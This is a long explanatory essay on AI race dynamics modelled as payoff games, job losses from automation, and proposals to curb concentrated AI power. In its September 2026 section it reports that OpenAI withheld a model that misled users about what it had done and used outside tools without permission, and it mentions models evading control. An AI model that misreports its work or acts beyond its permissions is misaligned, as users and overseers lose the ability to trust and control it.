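A lab earns more by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also goes fast. Both labs therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, since a lab that slowed down alone would lose money and the race would go on.

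Suppose a legislature imposes a penalty worth 1.5 on any lab that goes fast. Going fast is then worth 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while being careful is still worth 3 and 1. Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both labs get 3 and neither is penalized. The original payoffs explain why neither lab slowed down by itself, but not why there was no penalty.

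The penalty has to apply to both labs. If the labs are in different countries and only one government acts, the regulated lab is careful and gets 1, while its rival goes fast and gets 4. The regulated lab would have been better off with no law. American companies often make this argument about China.

### When expecting a race is enough

In the game without a penalty, a lab that races alone might get 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a rushed product or the lab can't fully control what it has built. If the other payoffs stay the same, a lab that expects its rival to be careful now does best by being careful too, since that gets it 3 instead of 2.5. But a lab that expects its rival to race still does best by racing.

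The lab's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If that probability is *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 2*p*. Going fast is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Being careful is better if *p* is above two thirds.

Suppose each lab thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will be careful. Being careful has an expected payoff of 2.6 and going fast 2.4, so both are careful. Then speeches and newspaper advertisements about an AI race lower each lab's estimate to 50 per cent. Being careful now has an expected payoff of 2 and going fast 2.25, so both race, and each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that the warnings were right. Talk of a race has caused one without any change in the technology or the law.

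Reassurance is useless if racing alone is worth 4, because a lab would gain by racing even if it were certain its rival would be cautious. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, a lab that believes its rival will be cautious does better by being cautious too. So the dispute about the AI race is partly about how much anyone would gain by winning it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to think that winning the race would benefit a country less than it seems. A country that hurried to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might lose control of it, and no state would gain if a rival lost control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states have the same incentive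 to share ways of keeping AI under control.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a randomly drawn ability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.6, there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers falls with "enmity", from 1 when there is none to 0, the same as a disaster, when enmity is full.

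Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, each team's precautions equal the range of ability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an ability range of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose precautions of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams, either halving the enmity or doubling the range of ability leads both to take full precautions. A wider range of ability has this effect because winning then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

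Information increases the risk of disaster, a result that *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. If two teams with full enmity each learn their own ability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting precautions, and stronger teams expect this and cut theirs.

If every team can see the others' abilities, the gap between the two best teams determines how careful the leader can be and still win. A leader far enough ahead can take full precautions.

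Nobody in this model can pass a law or sign an agreement, and enmity is a fixed number. In reality, politicians and executives raise and lower enmity all the time. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed something close to full enmity. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials who think that way about AI would accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

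### The "dangerous fiction"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race had risks apart from those of an actual race. They worried about developers cutting corners on safety. But they also thought the talk reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

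Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He thought this story was dangerous because it might come true.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), written by one of his co-authors and published in Transformer, sets out much of the evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. When California considered a bill in 2024 to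 make developers test their most powerful models for safety, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than thirty times and used it to argue for looser copyright rules on training data, among other things.

People can have a commercial motive for saying something true, so the evidence about China itself matters more. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a national AGI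 project would need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan, 2026).

American documents read very differently. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing the country as racing for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how *p* would fall in practice, with Chinese advocates of caution losing an argument at home because of an American document.

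In essays for a Cambridge University project, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (2026), a group of British experts warn that the race framing can become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices even if it is inaccurate. This is close to the charge of depoliticization, but it is aimed at people who want to speed up AI development, while much of the criticism of AI risk language is aimed at people who want to slow it down.

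The case that the race is a fiction has weaknesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author, and Rendall and colleagues, draw on one another's work, so their papers are not independent evidence. Published plans may not reveal what a government does in secret, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although their companies spend far less than their American rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also treats the race as largely a fiction, but it cites evidence against that view, including an announcement by the Bank of China that it would invest a trillion yuan and a report that Beijing told China's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

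### The case that the race is real

A country can be a dangerous competitor without wanting superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes of "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and sees no meaningful regulation of either. He thinks money and physical limits are the only constraints, and finds little sign of an arms control agreement. His evidence is mostly about what companies and governments do, so it is harder to dismiss as rhetoric than a speech would be.

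Others accept the race and want to win it. The political scientist Graham Allison calls it part of history's fiercest rivalry between a rising and a ruling power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead so it could use part of its lead to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate rules from a position of strength. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, he wanted the leader to have enough of a margin to be careful.

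Rendall and colleagues answer that China might go to war to stop the United States before it got that far, and that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about safety once it was ahead. Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion according to Transformer, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. This doesn't refute his argument, since he may have believed in the race before he invested.

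Several critics don't deny that the two countries compete, but they dispute that the race has a finish line. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that military AI has no fixed endpoint and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if an American lab reaches superintelligence, so the lead would matter only if it were decisive immediately. If these critics are right, a lab that races alone gets less than 4. But copying also discourages caution in one respect, since a careful leader can't count on staying ahead.

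Officials in Washington don't agree on what they are racing towards, either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the White House, defined winning as the world running on American technology. By that definition the race is for market share, and selling chips to China can count as success. Selling them would make little sense to someone who expected the winner to have permanent power over the loser.

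### How far ahead the United States is

The United States and China are not close in chips, though they should be if the race between them leaves no room for caution. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, an entry updated on 6 November 2026, that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In a report published the same day, Epoch AI put the centre's capacity at about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

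The gap in chip production is wider. AI chips need fast memory to feed data to their processors, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. By 2028 that lead should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia an advantage in computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

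The lead in models is much smaller. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 performed within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. A hundredfold lead in chips apparently doesn't produce a comparable lead in anything users would notice, so an American lab has less time to spare than one would expect from the chip figures.

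Policy can also shrink the US lead in chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The US government has allowed some H200 sales under certain conditions. If China catches up partly because Washington allowed these sales, American officials can't describe the narrowing gap as something that happened to them.

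The gap between American companies is far smaller than the gap in chips between the United States and China. Asia Society cites figures from Cursor, a popular coding tool, showing that its most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that the current race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. Congress could penalize all of those companies at once, as the game requires. A law that slowed them all would reduce the American lead over China by some amount, and Congress would have to decide how much of that lead to give up for safety.

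### What the labs said and did in September 2026

The companies have long given reasons for continuing the race. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have said a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. Amodei has also proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

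On 12 September 2026, days after an employee quit Anthropic over safety, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He wrote that companies had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also asked for independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed in social media posts. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

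If the payoff for racing alone is 2.5, statements like these might be enough, provided the labs believe each other. If it is 4, they would do little without a penalty for racing, because each lab would want the others to slow down while it carried on. Within days the industry was divided over whether to coordinate at all, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

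Two weeks after the essay, OpenAI did hold back a model. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools, without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release safely. Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety.

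No law had forced OpenAI to do this, and its rivals had not all agreed to hold back their own models. So going fast was not always the better choice for a lab acting alone. OpenAI seems to have thought that being careful with this model was better than racing, probably because an agent that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, especially after a summer of news reports about AI systems going rogue.

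That is a smaller concession than the slowdown Amodei asked for. OpenAI gave up a release but kept working on more capable models, which Zeff reported it would concentrate on making safer. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The decision is good evidence that a company can choose when to release a model, but much weaker evidence about whether a company could slow its research while its rivals carried on.

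### How to tell whether an actor could have slowed down

One way to test an executive's claim that competition left no choice is to look at the company's lobbying. A lab stuck in the first game should welcome a penalty that also binds its rivals, since everyone would then get 3 instead of 2. If it fights every such law, it probably expects to win the race or doesn't think the danger is serious. A company can fairly object that a Californian law doesn't bind Chinese labs, but it should then support a federal law paired with an agreement with China, and its lobbying records would show whether it does.

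The effects of a delay on the company would also be evidence. Comparing OpenAI's customer numbers, sales and staff departures in October and November 2026 with those of its competitors would help show whether holding back a model endangers a leading company. A company could withstand losing a few customers for a few weeks. The view that the race is a structure would gain support if a lab slowed down, lost its staff and funding to a rival, and the rival then released an equally dangerous system on the original date.

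Internal documents would be better still, because they record what people expected at the time. Board papers might show that executives estimated the cost of an extra month of testing and found it affordable, in which case the early release was their choice. If nobody asked for an estimate, the executives didn't know whether they had a choice. Companies rarely volunteer such papers, but courts and legislative committees can demand them.

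A government's claim that it cannot slow down should be judged by whether it has made a serious offer to its rival. Aschenbrenner's plan and the Action Plan both assume that China would not agree to acceptable terms without pressure. Washington could find out by proposing limits that each side can verify, though verification is difficult because improving software may eventually allow dangerous systems to run on ordinary hardware. In May 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. If China refused a limit that both sides could verify, American officials would have much better grounds for saying that they cannot slow down.

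## Is job loss from AI a hazard or a decision about who gains?

Employers who replace staff with AI often make the same excuse as AI labs racing each other, that competitors left them no choice. Scholars debated this excuse long before AI, often using the mechanical tomato harvester as an example.

### The tomato harvester

From the 1940s to the early 1960s, researchers at the University of California, Davis bred a tough tomato that ripened all at once and built a machine to harvest it. Growers of tomatoes for ketchup and canning adopted it quickly. Machines picked about 0.5 per cent of California's crop in 1961 and 99.9 per cent in 1970, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021).

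Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, used the tomato harvester to argue that a technology can benefit some people and harm others without anyone plotting it. The machine was so expensive that only large growers could use it profitably. Winner wrote that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that about 32,000 jobs were lost. Butterick repeats these figures in *Extinction-level capitalism*, an essay about AI.

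Estimates of how many growers were lost differ. Carlisle-Cummins (2015), in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine*, writes that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years and calls this 82 per cent, though it is 89. Eric Thor and John Mamer, economists at Berkeley, listed only 1,072 Californian growers of canning tomatoes in 1964, before most farms had the machine. If that count is right, a fall to 600 is 44 per cent. Many farmers did not plant tomatoes every year, which may explain some of the difference. Friedland and Barton (1975), in *Destalking the Wily Tomato*, also found that production had moved to fewer and more specialised growers, so the decline itself is not in doubt.

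Harvest work fell from about 379,000 worker-weeks in 1964 to 155,000 in 1970, although the tomato crop grew by 12 per cent. But cheaper tomatoes also created more work in planting, trucking and canning. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* quotes the head of the engineering department, who said these new jobs more than made up for the lost ones. Economists who simulated the industry with and without the harvesting machine concluded that the new jobs made up for much of the loss. Cannery jobs did not necessarily help former pickers, though. Most of the pickers had been Mexican guest workers under the Bracero programme, which Congress let expire in 1964, so many had lost their legal right to the work before the machine arrived.

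The purpose of the tomato harvester project was to replace pickers, though nobody seems to have set out to ruin small farms. The university's engineers gave tomatoes priority after labour shortages and strikes in the Second World War, and the growers' association paid for a crash programme once Congress began to debate ending Bracero. The agricultural economist Philip Martin, writing for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which campaigns for lower immigration, counts two decisions by public bodies, funding research and ending Bracero, among the policies that brought the machine in.

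Growers of other crops lost the same guest workers and responded differently. Lemon growers raised wages, added health insurance and paid holidays, and spread the picking over more of the year. In one association of about 300 growers, the number of pickers roughly halved between 1966 and 1972, and the average picker worked 55 days a year instead of 31. Wages rose by more than half, but the cost of harvesting a box rose by less than a fifth. But white asparagus growers' wage costs jumped, a harvesting machine never quite worked, and Taiwanese exporters took their market within a few years.

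The gains from the tomato harvester were large enough to compensate the pickers it displaced. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated that society's gross return on the harvester research was around 1,000 per cent, and that the return would still have been very favourable if the pickers had been paid their lost wages. The pickers received nothing because they were unorganised and nobody asked on their behalf.

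*No Hands Touch the Land*, by Science for the People, reports that farm workers' representatives later wanted the state to halt research on labour-saving machines until it had studied their effects and provided for displaced workers. A university vice-president, James Kendrick, admitted that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying those effects. In 1979 activists sued the university, arguing that federal law intended the research money to help family farms. They won at first and lost on appeal ten years later, but by then the university had opened a centre for small farms. Martin writes that such lawsuits, along with a growing supply of farm workers, made research on labour-saving machines dwindle in the 1970s.

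### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Economists have since modelled when a machine like the harvester hurts workers in general. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers workers' share of income through what they call the *displacement effect*. The *productivity effect* works the other way, because cheaper production makes the economy richer and raises demand for the tasks people still do. New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did for programmers, and this restores some of workers' share.

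Suppose output consists of 100 equally important tasks, of which people do 60. In the simplest version of the model, workers then get 60 per cent of income, or 600 out of an output of 1,000. If machines take over six of those tasks, labour's share falls to 54 per cent. Whether total wages also fall depends on how much cheaper the machines are. If they do the six tasks a fifth more cheaply, output rises by just over one per cent, because the saving applies to only six tasks in 100, and wages drop to about 547. For wages to get back to 600, output would have to grow by 11 per cent, which would require machines more than four-fifths cheaper than the workers they replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that barely beat the workers "so-so technologies". A mediocre customer-service bot is therefore worse for workers than a brilliant one, as long as the brilliant one leaves enough other tasks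 for people.

Labour's share would also return to 60 per cent if six new tasks for people replaced six old ones that machines did. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement cut the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks added almost as much. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement cut demand by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks added only 0.35. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share within industries, so their estimates may partly reflect other causes, such as weaker unions.

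Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023) take this further in *Power and Progress*, a history of technology and wages. They argue that the balance between replacing people and giving them new tasks is a choice, made mostly by whoever funds and directs research. They reject the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself. In their view, productivity raised wages when new machines made each worker more useful and workers had enough power to claim a share, and neither condition held for decades of Britain's industrial revolution.

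The tomato case partly supports the view that job loss is a decision, since a public university chose the project and political pressure later helped to change its priorities. But it is hard to predict whether a tool will replace people or help them. A language model that drafts legal letters might help a junior lawyer take on more clients or let the firm stop hiring junior lawyers, and the developer need not decide which.

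### Ten workers and a tool

An employer usually decides who gains. Suppose ten people do a firm's bookkeeping at a total cost of $500,000 a year, and an AI tool costing $100,000 a year lets six people do the same work. The firm could dismiss the other four. It could instead keep all ten at 60 per cent of their hours, which provides as much labour as six full-time workers, and pay them 80 per cent of their old wages.

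| | Payroll | Tool | Owners' gain | Lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $500,000 | none | none | none |
| Dismiss four | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000, all of it borne by four people |
| Keep ten at 60% of hours, 80% of pay | $400,000 | $100,000 | none | $100,000, shared by ten people |
| Keep ten at 60% of hours, 70% of pay | $350,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000, shared by ten people |

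The technology is the same in every row below the first. In the third row, the ten workers lose a fifth of their income but gain two free days a week, and their hourly pay rises by a third. The owners could also dismiss four people and give them the first year's saving as severance, $25,000 each, or half a year's pay.

Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that managers, not AI, take away people's work. They decide to cut jobs because they expect it to be profitable, and what is profitable depends a good deal on law and politics. Rehak adds that stories of unstoppable mass unemployment help companies that sell AI and employers whose frightened staff will accept low wages.

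The employer's answer is that a rival might choose the second row and do the same work for $400,000, and could then undercut the firm that kept all ten workers by up to a fifth. If customers care mainly about price, the generous firm shrinks and its workers may lose their jobs anyway. Butterick, though very critical of the AI industry, agrees that employers have strong incentives to cut staff before their competitors do. Employers face the same collective action problem as the two racing labs, and the asparagus growers' experience shows that it can be real.

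Owners do not necessarily gain. If every firm dismisses four people, competition pushes prices down until customers get most of the $100,000. Lower prices might save the jobs, but sales would have to rise by two thirds to keep all ten people busy. The tomato crop more than doubled between 1964 and 1975, yet harvest work fell by a third.

Prices help to test the excuse that competition forced the dismissals. If it did, the savings should mostly go into lower prices. If they go into higher profits, the owners could have kept more people. Butterick describes a technology company whose chief executive dismissed 40 per cent of the staff in early 2026, gave AI as the reason, and saw the share price rise by nearly 25 per cent. Investors evidently expected the owners to keep much of the saving.

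### A tax that favours the machine

Now suppose the tool costs $210,000 a year and does the work of four people who earn $200,000 between them. Without taxes, the tool would cost the firm $10,000 a year more than the workers, so the four keep their jobs. If the government taxes labour at 25 per cent and equipment at 5 per cent, the workers cost the firm $250,000 and the tool costs $220,500. The firm now saves $29,500 a year by replacing them, even though the tool costs more before tax.

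The treasury collected $50,000 from the four jobs and collects $10,500 from the tool, so it loses $39,500, more than the firm gains. The four people also lose their wages. If they quickly found equally good jobs, the treasury would recover the lost revenue and the economy might be better off. The harm from the tax gap therefore depends on people staying out of work. The firm would keep its staff if the tax on equipment were above about 19 per cent, or if the tax on labour fell to 5 per cent.

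These rates are close to the real ones. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They estimated that it taxed equipment and software at about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. They calculated that moving to the best mix of rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent and labour's share of income by a little under one percentage point.

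Those gains are modest and come from a model. Part of what the government takes from wages pays for pensions that workers value, so counting it all as tax may exaggerate the gap between taxes on labor and equipment. Most firms also rent AI by subscription instead of buying equipment, so the estimates fit AI only roughly. But legislators chose this gap, and Congress reaffirmed that choice in 2025 by permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Forecasts of job losses under these rules therefore partly reflect the effects of tax law.

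### What the job figures showed in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 the job market for American office workers had clearly worsened, but economists disagreed about how much AI was to blame. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was small where they use it for help.

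The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but not for causes that affect junior staff in particular. If companies hired too many young programmers in 2021, for example, they would later hire fewer with or without AI. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found the same pattern using a different method. In data on 285,000 US firms, those that adopted AI cut back on junior staff relative to those that didn't, mostly by hiring fewer.

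In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with disruption among workers under 26 in a few occupations, because they are a small part of the workforce. The study also covers a period when AI was much weaker than what employers had a year later.

The most discussed figures of 2026 came from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. In November the two groups calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most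 of the missing workers had never been hired, rather than having lost their jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the growth trend from 2015 to 2019 and got a shortfall of about three million, or two million after a generous allowance for error. The smaller estimate used the trend from 2005 to 2019, which includes the financial crisis. Neither calculation identifies a cause. The November report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of the losses to late 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly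 have started the decline, though it may well have prolonged it.

Employers' own accounts are more positive. In a survey of nearly 1,500 executives by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, 46 per cent of those whose firms had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent said they had reduced it (Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026)). But the survey counts firms, so it could miss a net fall in hiring if one large company stops recruiting graduates while dozens of small ones each take on one more. Executives may also be reluctant to admit cutting junior jobs. CareerForce, a Minnesota state service, cites the investment firm SignalFire's finding that new graduates made up 7 per cent of hires at the biggest technology companies, down from 15 per cent before the pandemic.

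Workers are also getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. In December 2026 International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, all the income earned from production in the country, in the third quarter. On that measure 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The task model predicts a fall like this when displacement exceeds the creation of new tasks. But huge profits at companies that sell chips and AI would also lower labour's share, even if none of their customers had replaced any workers.

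Slow hiring is also harder to contest than dismissal. Levanon describes a manager who decides not to hire this quarter and then makes the same decision again. There is no announcement to protest against, and the people who would have been hired don't know it. Slow hiring looks more like a hazard than the harvester did, although it consists entirely of decisions.

### Who gets a say

Retraining disturbs employers less than any other response to job loss. They decide what to automate, and workers adapt, often at public expense or their own. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million American workers may need to leave shrinking occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require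 a credential, and more than 70 per cent of the shrinking ones are in the lowest-paid two fifths of the workforce. Low-paid workers would therefore have to pay for much of this retraining unless someone else does.

Retraining also relies on forecasts, which have a poor record. Around 1970, a study for the US Department of Labor concluded that machines would eliminate the need for seasonal farm workers within a decade, and the researchers wanted programmes to prepare these workers for other jobs. Martin reports that the country still has about 2.5 million hired farm workers.

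Under collective bargaining, workers take part in the decision itself. The Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with the big Las Vegas casino companies entitle a worker who loses a job to technology to $2,000 for each year of service. The tomato pickers never got such a payment. The six-year contract that covers dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, agreed in 2025, goes further and rules out full automation. Such clauses can be enforced. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news organisation Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI-written summaries and reports without the required notice and human oversight.

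Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few of them work in the offices that are losing jobs. Unions also mainly represent people who already have jobs. A generous severance clause doesn't help a graduate the firm never hires, and might make the firm more reluctant to hire.

Shorter hours have been tried on a large scale. In 1993 Volkswagen and the German union IG Metall agreed to cut the working week from 36 hours to 28.8, with workers giving up part of their annual pay, to avoid about 30,000 dismissals. A government can shorten hours at every firm at once, which removes the fear of being undercut by domestic competitors, but the result depends on the terms. When France shortened its week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, most workers kept their monthly pay, so each hour cost employers more. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz (2002) found that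 the workers affected became more likely to lose their jobs. In the bookkeeping example, the tool's savings pay for the higher hourly wage, and the arrangement would fail without them.

Legislators set taxes and public spending, and their decisions also cover people without an employer. They could cut taxes on labour to bring them closer to taxes on equipment, but the cut would also apply to millions of jobs that nobody meant to automate, and somebody would have to make up the lost revenue. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers who can choose between several offers can demand better wages and conditions. Others would give citizens a stake in the owners' gains through a public wealth fund. Each of these policies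 would cost some people money to benefit others, and a graduate who never got an interview can influence the choice only by voting.

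## Concentrated power in AI: risk rules, antitrust or public ownership

A public wealth fund would pay an unemployed graduate a share of AI's profits. The version that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in June 2026 would also give the public half the votes in every large American AI company. Other politicians want the companies to prove that their models are safe, and some campaigners want competition authorities to break the companies up. All of these proposals respond to a few firms' control of advanced AI, but their supporters disagree about why that control is a problem.

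| Response | The problem | Who decides | What changes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rules | A model may kill people or escape control | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with outside inspectors | How companies test and release models | Owners keep their power as long as nothing explodes |
| Antitrust | A few firms can shut out rivals and overcharge | Competition agencies and judges | Which businesses a firm may own, and its deals with others | New rivals race harder |
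| Public shares | Billionaires make the decisions and keep the gains | A commission the president appoints | Who votes and who gets the dividends | The state comes to want high share prices |
| Public models | Everyone depends on private suppliers | Public agencies and universities | What customers can choose | The public model is too weak to matter |

### Three bills about dangerous models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Under all three, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could still pass stronger laws.

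- The *FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on licensed private inspectors.
- The *MONITOR Act*, which the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It also relies on outside inspectors.
- The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

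The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The model must also have helped someone with a weapon, committed something like a serious crime without real human oversight, or evaded control.

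Suppose one company's AI runs payroll, benefits and procurement in every ministry. The company triples its prices and refuses to serve a city whose mayor has criticised it. However much power the company has gained, this is not a catastrophic risk under the bill, because nobody dies and no model escapes.

The July bill uses company size only to decide how many duties each developer has. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish some information about it. Developers with revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the past three years, would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company would have to hire an inspector for continuous assessment. A company with 90 per cent of the market would have the same duties as one with 20 per cent if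 both were above the top thresholds. The July bill does not limit ownership or market share, and Hashim and colleagues report no such limit in the other two proposals or in the revised FRONTIER Act.

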